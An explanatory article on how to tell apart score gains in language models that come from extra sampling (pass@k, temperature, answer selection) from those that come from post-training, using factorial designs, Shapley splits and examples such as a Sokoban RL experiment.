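# Telling gains from extra sampling apart from gains from training in language models

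## Two ways a model's score can rise

A language model generates text by random draws, so it can get a problem right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Suppose it gets a particular maths problem right 10% of the time. The probability that twenty independent attempts all fail is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, which leaves an 88% chance that at least one is correct. The extra attempts don't change the model's weights, the numbers that are set by training and determine how the model behaves. A developer could reach the same 88% score by training the model further on problems of this kind until a single attempt succeeds 88% of the time.

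Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, describe the two traditional ways to improve any machine learning system as improving it at training time and at inference time, when people use the finished model. Training changes the model's weights, while inference-time methods leave them fixed and have the model answer several times. A published score can reflect both kinds of improvement, which differ greatly in value to anyone who relies on the score.

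The developer pays for training once, and it is expensive. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports that the reinforcement learning run for a single model of 6.7 billion parameters took about 320 GPU-days (equivalent to one graphics processor running for 320 days), on top of thousands of hours of human labelling. Sampling twenty answers per question avoids that expense, but every question then costs twenty times as much as it would with one answer. If training costs as much as generating a million answers (an invented figure) and lets one answer replace twenty, it pays for itself after about 53,000 questions. A popular chatbot reaches that number quickly, but a mathematician with one hard conjecture never does.

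Several attempts by a cheaper model can solve more problems than one attempt by an expensive model, and cost less. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) compared two models on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub. At 2024 prices, five attempts per issue by DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.62% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.70% for $51.

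That comparison counts an issue as solved if any of the five attempts passes the project's unit tests (small programs that run the code and check what it does). The 88% from sampling also assumes that something can identify the correct answer among the twenty. Good tests can do this for code, and a proof checker can do it for formal proofs. Medical questions usually have no such checker, and returning one of the twenty answers at random brings the success rate back to 10%, the same as asking once. The trained model gets 88% with a single answer.

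A model's score at one number of attempts is also a poor guide to its score at another. For example, two models might both get 10% on a test of 100 problems, one because it gets every problem right one time in ten, and the other because it always solves the same ten problems and never the rest. With twenty attempts per problem, the first model reaches about 88% and the second stays at 10%. Real models also differ in this way, though less sharply. In *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026), the best trained version of a 1.7-billion-parameter model led at one attempt per problem, but at 256 attempts it solved 47.5% of the problems, while the model from before training solved 51.2%. At 4 billion parameters the reversal did not appear (64.2% after training, 63.3% before), apparently because a length limit cut off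 21.6% of the earlier model's answers and only 1.2% of the trained model's.

### Policy, sampling and temperature

A *policy* is the probability distribution over answers that a model with given weights assigns to a prompt. Asked for 17 × 24, a small model might put 60% of its probability on answers that end in 408, the correct result, 15% on answers that end in 398, and the rest on various other answers. *Sampling* means drawing an answer from that distribution, which the model does one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Training changes the distribution, while extra sampling only draws more answers from it. The *starting checkpoint* is the model just before the training being studied, and the *trained model* is the same model afterwards.

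*Temperature* controls how random each draw is. The software divides the model's raw scores for the next token by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1, they have 94% and 6% at temperature 0.5, and 67% and 33% at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely token, which researchers call greedy decoding. The best temperature depends on the number of attempts. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that a model with 679 million parameters did best at 0.2 with a single attempt and at 0.8 with a hundred, since variety helps when only one attempt has to be right. So changing the temperature can change a model's score without any training or extra draws.

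### The kinds of training

Developers first train a model to predict a huge amount of text. Everything after that is *post-training*. Most of the post-training relevant here is of two kinds, which differ in what judges the model's answers. According to *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, preference training uses a learned judge, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a program.

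The learned judge is a *reward model*. People look at pairs of answers and pick the better one, and developers train a second model to predict people's choices by giving each answer a score. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) uses a scale on which an answer that scores one point above another should win the comparison about 73% of the time. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Stiennon's team added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting checkpoint. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. If people preferred a polite refusal to a rude one, the update raises the probability of the polite one relative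 to the rude one.

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) replaces the judge with a *verifier*, a procedure that marks an answer right or wrong without a human labeller. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the reward as 1 if the final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise. For code, the answer has to pass its unit tests. If the problem is 17 × 24, an answer of 408 earns 1 and an answer of 398 earns 0. The verifier checks only the final answer, so a muddled derivation that happens to reach 408 also earns 1.

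### Counting successes and choosing an answer

*Pass@1* is the average chance that a single answer is correct. *Pass@k*, also called *coverage*, is the average chance that at least one of k answers is correct. The *sampling budget*, written k or N, is the number of answers drawn per problem. For one problem with a known success rate p, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$.

Chen's team printed three example problems on which their model's success rates were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With twenty attempts, the model is almost certain to solve the first at least once and has a 98% chance of solving the second, but only about a 10% chance of solving the third. A hundred attempts raise the chance of solving the third to 39%. In practice, researchers don't know the exact success rates, so they estimate the chance of at least one success in k attempts (pass@k) from more than k samples.

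Pass@k measures how often at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A user wants one answer, so a real system needs a *selector* to choose it. In *best-of-N*, the system draws N answers and returns the one that a scoring rule ranks highest, for example the answer with the top reward-model score out of 64. If the scoring rule is a perfect checker, the success rate of best-of-N equals pass@N, but with a weaker rule it can be much lower.

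*Majority vote* needs no scoring rule. The system returns the most common final answer, so if twelve of twenty attempts at 17 × 24 give 408, it returns 408. This works when the model produces the correct answer more often than any single wrong one. Suppose that, on the earlier problem that the model gets right 10% of the time, the most common wrong answer turns up in 30% of attempts. Drawing more attempts from the same policy then makes the vote more likely to return that wrong answer, while pass@k on those same attempts climbs towards 100%.

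### Many answers or one longer answer

Extra computation can also go into a single answer, with the model reasoning at greater length or revising its work. This is usually called *sequential scaling*, while generating many independent answers is called *parallel scaling*. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) adds a third category, *internal scaling*, in which the model adjusts the length of its reasoning to the difficulty of the task.

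Pass@k fixes the number of answers but not their length, which training often changes. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a 4-billion-parameter model before and after RLVR on 120 competition problems. The trained model's answers averaged 6,504 tokens, compared with 3,248 for the starting checkpoint. On average, one attempt from the trained model therefore used about as many tokens as two from the starting checkpoint, so comparing them at one attempt each would attribute to training any gain that came from the longer answers.

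Whether separate solutions or longer answers make better use of tokens depends on what one measures. In *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025), sampling up to ten separate solutions raised coverage much more than up to forty rounds of self-revision did for the same number of tokens, in both models tested. But coverage equals accuracy only with a perfect checker. With majority vote as the selector, longer answers look better. In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), sequential scaling was more token-efficient, and parallel scaling was ahead only on waiting time, reaching the same accuracy up to 1.6 times faster.

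The gain from extra sampling also depends on how difficult the problems are. Once the easier ones are solved, solving each further problem through independent attempts often takes exponentially more computation, according to *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026). *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) found that a particular mix of revision and fresh attempts worked best on harder questions. Choosing the mix to suit each question's difficulty beat plain best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the computation.

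### A short history

The models in the older papers are long obsolete, but the way they set up the comparison is still in use.

In 2020, Stiennon's team used best-of-N, with N up to 2,048, as a simple but inefficient way to test their reward models. They noticed that when best-of-N and reinforcement learning reached the same average reward, human labellers judged the results to be of similar quality. This meant that selecting among samples could substitute for training, even though it left the model's weights unchanged.

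Pass@k comes from research on code generation. Chen's team at OpenAI credit it to Kulal and colleagues in 2019, and used it to test Codex, a GPT model they had trained further on public code. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt at each. Another round of training raised that to 37.7%, while giving the original Codex a hundred attempts at each problem raised it to 70.2%. With a hundred attempts, the retrained model scored 77.5% when the answer was chosen using the unit tests, and 44.5% when it was chosen by highest average log-probability per token. Sampling had therefore added about 40 points to its one-attempt score, and about 33 of them depended on having the tests.

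Nakano's team then compared best-of-64 sampling with reinforcement learning on a model that browsed the web to answer questions. People preferred best-of-64 answers to the starting checkpoint's 68% of the time, and preferred the reinforcement-learning model's answers to the checkpoint's 58% of the time. The team named extra computation as one possible reason for best-of-64's lead, since it generated 64 answers per question instead of one. Combining the two methods improved little on best-of-64 alone, so gains from training and sampling don't necessarily add up. The team suggested that this may be because both methods optimize for the same reward model, or because reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied, which leaves less to choose from.

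By 2024 Brown's team were treating repeated sampling as a separate way of scaling, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, 250 attempts raised DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct's score from 15.9% to 56%, above the best single-attempt result at the time, 43%. The team also found two limits. No model in the small Pythia family solved any of a set of competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. And on maths problems without an automatic checker, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised one Llama model's coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the largest gain from choosing answers by voting or with a reward model was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

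In 2025 the argument turned to RLVR, which had by then produced large gains in pass@1. Yue's team reported that starting checkpoints overtook their trained versions once k was large enough. They concluded that the training had mostly made the model more likely to give answers it could already produce (*sharpening*), and had not made new problems solvable (*expansion*). The dispute is still open. Zhang's team describe the question as debated, and *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that trained agents (models that act over many steps) instead stayed ahead of their starting checkpoints as the number of attempts grew. Part of the difficulty is that whether a problem is "solvable" depends on the number of attempts allowed. Brown's team point out that a model which gives every possible text a nonzero probability would solve everything with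 unlimited attempts, so the dispute is really about what models can solve in a practical number of attempts.

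## The four measurements that split a gain

Suppose a developer reports that its model used to solve 20.7% of a set of puzzles and now solves 55.0%. Between the two tests, the developer trained the model further and raised the number of attempts per puzzle from one to 128. The two scores can't show how much each change contributed. That takes four scores: one attempt and 128 attempts per puzzle, both before and after the further training. Statisticians call this a two-by-two factorial design.

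The four scores need only two rounds of sampling, because 128 attempts at every puzzle give both a model's pass@1 and its pass@128.

Write $A_0(k)$ for the starting checkpoint's score with k attempts per problem, and $A_1(k)$ for the trained model's. The *training effect* at budget k is the difference between the models when both get k attempts:

$$T(k) = A_1(k) - A_0(k)$$

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning*, define it this way too, and also hold the method of drawing answers fixed. The *sampling effect* is the difference between a large budget K and a single attempt for the same model:

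$$S_0 = A_0(K) - A_0(1), \qquad S_1 = A_1(K) - A_1(1)$$

Each kind of effect comes in two versions, and nothing forces the two to agree. The *interaction* is the amount by which they disagree, and it comes out the same whichever kind one starts from:

$$I = T(K) - T(1) = S_1 - S_0$$

If the interaction $I$ is zero, training adds the same number of points at either budget, and the total gain is the sum of a training part and a sampling part. If it isn't zero, the total is $T(1) + S_0 + I$, and $I$ can't be attributed to training or sampling alone.

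### The Sokoban experiment

*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Zeng et al., 2026) reports all four scores for a small language model that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box onto a target square. Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 200 steps with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm). They then gave the original and trained models 128 attempts at each of 64 puzzles not used in training.

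| | 1 attempt | 128 attempts | Sampling effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 20.7% | 76.6% | +55.9 |
| Trained model | 46.5% | 55.0% | +8.5 |
| Training effect | +25.8 | −21.6 | Interaction: −47.4 |

Training more than doubled the chance that a single attempt succeeds. But with 128 attempts the starting checkpoint solved 49 of the 64 puzzles at least once, and the trained model solved about 35 on average.

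The trained model's figures are averages over five training runs, which varied a lot. The 95% intervals are 46.5% ± 14.7 points at one attempt and 55.0% ± 11.3 points at 128. Even at the low end of the first interval, the trained model beats the starting checkpoint at one attempt (31.8% against 20.7%), and even at the high end of the second, it trails at 128 (66.3% against 76.6%). Luck in the training runs is therefore unlikely to explain the reversal. The intervals leave out some other uncertainty, because every run used the same 64 puzzles and was compared with the same single evaluation of the starting checkpoint.

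A negative interaction means that training and sampling partly substitute for each other. Some substitution is expected, because if the trained model solves a puzzle on its first attempt, the other 127 attempts can't improve the result. If the trained model's advantage had merely disappeared by 128 attempts, the interaction would have been −25.8. The remaining −21.6 is an actual loss, because the starting checkpoint solved more puzzles at least once in 128 attempts than the trained model did.

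In other experiments, the interaction is weaker or has the opposite sign. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compared Polaris-4B-Preview, a model trained with reinforcement learning, with its starting checkpoint, Qwen3-4B, on competition maths. The trained model's lead shrank as the number of samples grew, so the interaction was negative, but the starting checkpoint never caught up.

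In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions that need two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. The trained model and the starting checkpoint were nearly tied at the smallest budgets, but with 64 attempts the trained model solved 81 of 100 questions and the starting checkpoint solved 77. This is weak evidence of a real difference, because only six questions separate the two models. The trained model alone solved five of them, and the starting checkpoint alone solved one. If each of the six had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 22% of the time.

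### Dividing the total between training and sampling

In the Sokoban example, the score rises 34.3 points, from 20.7% to 55.0%. We can divide this gain by making the two changes one at a time, but the result depends on their order. If training comes first, the score rises to 46.5% and then to 55.0%, so training contributes +25.8 points and sampling +8.5. If sampling comes first, the score rises to 76.6% and then falls to 55.0%, so sampling contributes +55.9 points and training −21.6. Both splits add up to 34.3 points, but training accounts for 75% of the gain in the first and −63% in the second.

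Neither order is more correct than the other. The developer trained the model before drawing 128 answers from it, but could also have drawn 128 answers from the starting checkpoint before training began. The same problem arises in financial forecasting. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) points out that when analysts change the inputs one at a time, the order they choose determines which input the interaction is assigned to.

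A common remedy is to average over all the possible orders. The result is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a group among its members. With two changes there are only two orders:

$$\bar{T} = \frac{T(1) + T(K)}{2} = \frac{25.8 - 21.6}{2} = 2.1$$

$$\bar{S} = \frac{S_0 + S_1}{2} = \frac{55.9 + 8.5}{2} = 32.2$$

The parts still add up to 34.3, and no one has to choose an order. Giving each change its effect alone plus half of the interaction produces the same numbers, 25.8 − 23.7 = 2.1 and 55.9 − 23.7 = 32.2. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) proves that the two methods agree for any number of factors.

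The order-averaged split therefore assigns 2.1 points, or 6% of the gain, to training, even though training had a large effect at both budgets. It adds 25.8 points for someone who takes one answer and subtracts 21.6 for someone who takes 128. The 2.1 is the average of these two effects, so no user would see a difference of that size. Variation between training runs could also move it by as much as 13 points either way, so even its sign is unknown.

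Averages can also hide large effects in other evaluations. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested how models' safety scores depend on the scaffold, meaning the prompts and tools around the model. The scaffold made a negligible difference on average across all models and tests, but it changed one model's score on one test by as much as 47.5 points.

Percentages also divide by the total gain, so when that gain is close to zero, small errors produce enormous percentages. *CO-GRAFT* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) uses Shapley values to divide the gain from reinforcement learning among four jobs that a search agent does: reasoning, deciding whether to search, writing the query and giving the final answer. The trained model did some of the jobs and its starting checkpoint did the rest, in all 16 combinations. For this reason, the paper reports shares only for gains of at least four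 points, but even those shares can be odd. One small Llama model gained 16.1 points on a set of factual questions, and the shares were −23% for reasoning, 41% for the decision to search, 16% for the query and 66% for the answer. These add up to 100%, but "66% of the gain came from better answers" would be badly misleading, because one of the contributions is negative. The paper therefore gives the interactions separately, in points, even where the total gain is too small to divide.

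An order-averaged split is reasonable when the parts must sum to the total gain and the interaction is small, because every order then gives nearly the same answer. When the interaction is as large as in Sokoban, the four scores are much more informative than any split of them.

### Why the starting checkpoint is the control

Training reduced the share of puzzles the model could solve in 128 attempts from 76.6% to 55.0%. The trained model's scores alone, 46.5% on the first attempt and 55.0% with retries, look healthy and don't show this drop.

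Comparing two trained models can't show whether either improved on the starting checkpoint. Oh's team also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a variant of PPO that raises the sampling temperature on puzzles the model keeps failing and lowers it on puzzles it has mastered. This version scored 61.1% with one attempt and 69.7% with 128, about 15 points above ordinary PPO at both budgets. That difference is useful when choosing a training method, but the starting checkpoint scored 76.6% with 128 attempts, so both methods lowered the score at that budget, the variant by less.

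A comparison in the experiment by Zhai and colleagues can mislead in a similar way. They trained one model with reinforcement learning and another with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked examples, using the same 200 problems for both. With 64 attempts at each two-search question, the reinforcement-learning model solved 81 questions and the fine-tuned model solved 73. The starting checkpoint solved 77, so only half of the eight-question lead is improvement from reinforcement learning, and the other half is there because fine-tuning made the model worse.

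The control also has to be the model from immediately before the training in question. Oh's team started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been through general post-training, so the +25.8 and the −21.6 measure the effect of 200 steps of PPO on Sokoban. Using the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B as the control would have mixed in the effects of the general post-training. Chandradevan and colleagues used the exact model from which each reinforcement learning run began, with the same prompt as the run.

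### Measuring at more than two budgets

The four Sokoban scores cover only two budgets, one attempt per puzzle and 128. The models' ranking reverses somewhere between them, but the scores don't show where, so a user who plans on eight attempts per puzzle can't tell from them which model to choose.

The choice of endpoints can also determine what a study finds. Sun and colleagues compared a starting checkpoint with its trained version on maths problems under 24 ways of drawing answers. With one, two or four attempts, the starting checkpoint did worse than the trained model under all 24. It matched or beat the trained model under two of them with eight attempts, and under 13 with 16 attempts. If the study had stopped at four attempts, it would have found a consistent advantage for training and no sign of a limit.

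Once a model has made 128 attempts at every problem, the same attempts can be reused to estimate pass@2, pass@4 and every other value up to pass@128. Oh's team reports results for other models at each doubling from 1 to 128. They warn that the last point on the curve is the noisiest. With exactly 128 attempts, the estimate of pass@128 for each problem is a single yes or no, while pass@8 averages over the many ways of choosing eight attempts from the 128. Drawing more attempts than the largest budget of interest reduces this noise.

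Agents can be limited in the number of searches per attempt as well as the number of attempts. Zhai and colleagues varied both, allowing zero to five searches per attempt and 1 to 64 attempts, and measured every combination. An agent that can search only once per attempt can't look up a director's name and then use it in a second search, so extra attempts won't make up for the missing search unless the agent makes a lucky guess. The training effect then has a value for each combination of attempts and searches, and a comparison that varies only the number of attempts can miss a difference in how well the two models use a second search.

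### Ceilings and the choice of scale

No score can exceed 100%, so two models will often score close together if both get enough attempts. The gap in points shrinks even if training had the same effect on every problem. For example, on an invented test, the starting checkpoint might have a 2% chance of solving each problem on any one attempt, and training might double this to 4%.

| Attempts | Starting checkpoint | Trained model | Training effect, points | Training effect, log-odds |
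|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 4.0% | +2.0 | +0.7 |
| 32 | 47.6% | 72.9% | +25.3 | +1.1 |
| 256 | 99.4% | 99.997% | +0.6 | +5.3 |

Measured in points, the training effect grows from 2 at 1 attempt to 25 at 32 attempts, then almost vanishes at 256. A study that measured at 1 and 32 attempts would report a positive interaction, and one that measured at 32 and 256 would report a negative one, even though the training is the same in both.

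The last column uses *log-odds*, another common scale. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the *odds*, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. They stretch differences near 0% and 100%, where a point is harder to gain. On this scale the training effect keeps growing, so the interaction from 32 to 256 attempts is about +4.2, while the same four scores give about −25 in points. Log-odds aren't automatically better. On a test of 64 problems a model can easily score exactly 100%, where the log-odds are infinite, and just below that a single problem can change them a great deal.

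If one model is ahead at one attempt and behind at 128, that reversal holds on any scale that preserves the order of scores. In log-odds, for example, the Sokoban training effects are +1.2 at one attempt and −1.0 at 128. A gap that only narrows, like the one between Polaris-4B-Preview and Qwen3-4B, is weaker evidence that training reduced the benefit of sampling, because a ceiling on scores can narrow a gap by itself.

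Dividing the sampling effect by the room for improvement also checks for a ceiling effect. The Sokoban starting checkpoint fails 79.3% of the time with one attempt, and 128 attempts raise its success rate by 55.9 points, or 70% of the possible gain. The trained model fails 53.5% of the time with one attempt, and 128 attempts add 8.5 points, or 16% of the possible gain. So the trained model gains less from retries even after allowing for its higher starting score.

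### Which effect answers which question

For a product that gives each user one answer, the relevant number is the training effect at one attempt, and neither model's score at 128 attempts matters. On Sokoban, the training effect at one attempt is +25.8 points, so the trained model is clearly the better choice.

For a system that makes many attempts, the relevant figure is the training effect at the number of attempts it will make. At 128 attempts, this effect is −21.6, so the starting checkpoint is better, provided the player can restart the puzzle and recognise a solution. If nothing can recognise a correct answer, all four scores should measure how often the system's final answer is correct.

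A developer who already has one of the models and is deciding whether to pay for more attempts needs the sampling effect for that model. On Sokoban, going from one attempt to 128 adds 55.9 points for the starting checkpoint and 8.5 for the trained model. A developer who used the first figure to plan a budget for the trained model would overestimate the gain by 47.4 points.

A claim that training gave the model a new capability needs evidence from the training effect at large budgets, because sharpening alone can raise the score at one attempt. Even at a large budget, the average doesn't show which problems the model gained or lost. The −21.6 on Sokoban means that the trained models solved fewer puzzles overall in 128 attempts, but they may still have solved some that the starting checkpoint never did. Checking this requires a list of the puzzles each model solved.

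## Matching prompts, temperature and answer length

The trained model's score minus the starting checkpoint's measures the effect of training only if the test conditions are fair to both. Identical settings can be unfair, because post-training fits a model to a particular prompt format and usually changes how varied and how long its answers are. Settings that suit one model can therefore greatly lower the other's score.

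### Prompt and harness

A pretrained model has learned only to continue text, so it has no set way to end its turn in a conversation or to call a tool (a program it can run, such as a product search). Post-training teaches both. If a benchmark recognises tool calls only in the post-trained model's format, the pretrained model scores zero even when it picks the right tool and gives it the right inputs.

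A *harness*, meaning the prompts, tools and parsing around a model, can supply the missing format without any training. Oh and colleagues wrote a simple one for pretrained models. It describes the tools as Python functions, specifies JSON for calls and converts the model's text into working calls. It also stops the model when it starts to write the tool's reply, since a pretrained model would otherwise generate the reply itself and continue. The prompt contains no solved tasks, so it can't show the model how to solve them.

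They tested eight pretrained models with and without this harness on BFCL, a benchmark of multi-step tool use. With 32 attempts per task, the harness raised the models' average coverage from 15.19% to 49.13%. Without it, the models had to use the chat format of their post-trained versions, and six of the eight scored zero. On ACEBench, another tool-use benchmark, the pretrained models' coverage was already 89.25% without the harness and fell to 87.69% with it. The post-trained models did worse with the harness, and their average coverage on BFCL fell from 61.9% to 37.1%.

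For the largest Gemma 4 model, with 31 billion parameters, the choice of harness determines whether post-training appears to help or hurt on BFCL:

| Format | 1 attempt, before and after post-training | 32 attempts, before and after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Chat format for both | 0.0% → 78.0% (+78.0) | 0.0% → 83.0% (+83.0) |
| Harness for both | 32.8% → 7.5% (−25.3) | 86.5% → 21.5% (−65.0) |
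| Harness before, chat format after | 32.8% → 78.0% (+45.2) | 86.5% → 83.0% (−3.5) |

Within each of the first two rows, the models are tested in the same way, but the training effect at 32 attempts differs by 148 points between the rows. In the third row, each model gets the format that suits it, and post-training brings a large gain at one attempt and a small loss at 32. At 128 attempts the loss is 7 points, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 12.

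### Identical prompts or the best prompt for each model

Yue and colleagues gave both models the same prompt in their maths comparisons, the one used in the reinforcement learning, and left out worked examples in case these influenced the models' reasoning. The trained model had been trained with that prompt, while the starting checkpoint often replied to it with unformatted or nonsensical text. Some of the trained model's lead at one attempt may therefore come from formatting. Their main finding is that the starting checkpoint still overtook the trained model at large k, which is more convincing because the prompt favoured the trained model.

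The alternative is to give each model its best prompt. But this requires a search, and searching more thoroughly for one model biases the result. Oh and colleagues gave the pretrained models their purpose-built harness and the post-trained models each benchmark's default format, reasoning that people would use them this way. The assigned format wasn't always the better one. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved 87.6% of ACEBench tasks in 32 attempts with the default and 93.7% with the harness. Its pretrained version solved 90.4% with the harness and 95.2% without it. The measured effect of training is therefore −2.8 points with the paper's choice of formats, +3.3 with the harness for both models, and −1.5 with the better format for each.

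The right comparison depends on the decision. A developer who wants to swap a new model into an existing product without changing the prompts should test both models with the product's prompt. Someone who wants to know whether training created an ability should test each model with its own best prompt, because a model that can do the task may still fail to follow the format.

The most informative check is to run both models with both prompts, as in the Gemma table. Researchers who search for better prompts should try the same number for each model and choose among them using problems outside the test. They should also count the answers that the parser couldn't read. If these make up most of the starting checkpoint's failures, training has mainly taught formatting. Better formatting is a real improvement, and it was much of what post-training contributed for the smallest models in the study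 by Oh and colleagues. But a harness may be able to provide it with less compute.

### Temperature

Reinforcement learning usually makes a model's answers less varied. Researchers track this with *entropy*, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, the entropy is 0.50 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If training raises the likelier token to 94%, the entropy falls to 0.23 nats.

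If training did nothing except sharpen the model's probabilities exactly as halving the temperature would, doubling the trained model's temperature would restore the starting checkpoint's probabilities. Comparing the two models at the same temperature would then mostly measure a difference in randomness that anyone could reverse by changing that setting.

Yue and colleagues tested whether lower entropy explains the lost coverage, using Qwen2.5-7B and a version of it trained with RLVR. They ran the starting checkpoint at a temperature of 0.6 and raised the trained model's temperature until the two had about the same entropy. On problems from AMC 2023, a maths competition, raising the temperature from 0.6 to 0.9 increased the trained model's entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. Its pass@k improved slightly but was still lower than the starting checkpoint's. They concluded that lower entropy explains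 only part of the lost coverage.

This rules out the simplest explanation, that training reduced randomness by the same factor everywhere, but training may still have reduced variety at a few decisive steps. Two models can have the same average entropy while one varies mostly in which method it tries and the other in how it words a sentence. Raising the trained model's temperature also adds randomness to its arithmetic, where variety only does harm.

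Matching entropy doesn't necessarily give each model its best temperature, either. In the same paper, the starting checkpoint got worse above a temperature of 1.0 while the trained model stayed fairly stable, so a shared temperature of 1.2 would have favoured the trained model. Yue and colleagues used 0.6 for their main results because both models did well at that temperature.

Oh and colleagues also used one temperature for both models, 0.4 on BFCL and 0.7 on their other two benchmarks. They then raised it as far as 1.3 for four post-trained models on all three benchmarks. Coverage with many samples usually improved, but pass@1 didn't improve in any of the twelve cases, and in some it fell clearly. Their main comparison may therefore underestimate how many tasks the post-trained models can solve in 128 attempts. Temperature probably matters little for Gemma 4 31B, since its results hardly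 changed at higher settings.

### Spreading answers over several temperatures

Researchers can also sample a model at more than one temperature on the same problem. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* tested this on Qwen3-4B. Drawing more answers had not been enough for the model to match its RL-trained version, Polaris-4B-Preview. When the researchers pooled its answers from temperatures between 0 and 1.4, it solved 27 of the 30 problems on AIME 2025, a maths competition, at least once, as many as Polaris. Two of the three problems each model missed were the same.

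Qwen3-4B had a much larger sampling budget than Polaris in this comparison. The researchers drew 128 answers per problem from Qwen3-4B at each temperature and pooled them. If they used steps of 0.1, as they did elsewhere in the paper, the pool would contain about 1,800 answers per problem. They ran Polaris only at 1.4, the temperature its developers recommend. So Qwen3-4B could match Polaris's coverage without further training, but this took far more sampling, and Polaris might also have solved more problems if sampled at several temperatures.

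Another experiment in the paper tested whether the gain came from the extra answers or the extra temperatures. After the researchers discarded correct answers reached by invalid reasoning, Qwen3-4B at a single temperature solved no more AIME 2025 problems with 13,312 answers per problem than with 1,024. Spreading the answers over several temperatures raised coverage by 6.67 points.

On a 30-problem test, however, 6.67 points amounts to two problems. Results on individual problems are also weak evidence that the temperature mattered. The model solved one problem in 2 of 1,024 attempts at a temperature of 0.7 and in none at 0.9. If temperature made no difference, two successes would both fall in the 0.7 group a quarter of the time.

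A fair comparison tests both models over the same range of temperatures and picks the best temperature for each model at each k. The choice depends on k because higher temperatures tend to help only with many attempts, as the Codex results in the first section showed. The problems used to pick temperatures should be separate from those used to compare the models, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck. If one model gets a mixture of temperatures, the other should get one too, with the same total number of answers.

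### Length limits

Every evaluation stops an answer after some maximum number of tokens, and a model that hasn't given its final answer by then normally gets no credit. If the starting checkpoint's answers are long-winded and the trained model's aren't, a tight limit lowers the starting checkpoint's score more, and the difference looks like an effect of training.

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) compared DeepScaleR-1.5B, a maths model trained with RLVR, with its starting checkpoint on the same 1,000 problems under three limits.

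| Limit per answer | Starting checkpoint's answers cut off | Trained model's answers cut off | Training effect at 1 attempt | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 30.6% | 12.2% | +19.1 points | None up to 64 attempts |
| 16,000 tokens | 15.5% | 1.9% | +8.3 points | 27 attempts |
| 32,000 tokens | 5.6% | 0.4% | +7.6 points | 15 attempts |

Raising the limit from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens cut the trained model's lead from 19.1 points to 7.6, so about 60% of the apparent gain from training at 8,000 tokens came from the limit. The 8,000-token limit also obscured the crossover, which passed Yang's statistical test only at 32,000 tokens.

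A tight limit instead puts the trained model at a disadvantage when it writes longer answers than the starting checkpoint. Yang also tested DeepScaleR and a second RLVR-trained model, ProRL-1.5B, on 542 programming problems. With 8,000 tokens per answer, both beat their shared starting checkpoint at one attempt. With 2,000 tokens, the limit cut off 50% of the starting checkpoint's answers and between 61% and 82% of the trained models' answers. Both trained models then scored below the starting checkpoint at every number of attempts up to 64.

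Some pretrained models often keep generating until they reach the token limit. Under an 8,000-token limit, Qwen2.5-1.5B failed to finish 78% of its answers, compared with 2% for its RLVR-trained version. The trained version was still 38 points ahead at 128 attempts. The 7-billion, 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models rarely hit the limit before training, and the same training recipe left them slightly behind their starting checkpoints at 128 attempts. A higher limit may not help a model that keeps going after it has answered, but stopping generation at the first final answer might.

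Long answers tend to come from attempts that are going badly. In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) drew 100 answers to each of a set of maths problems and sorted the answers by length. On the hardest problems, reasoning models' shorter answers were right more often than their longer ones. Correcting for truncation by assuming that unfinished answers would have been right as often as finished ones would therefore probably give a model too much credit.

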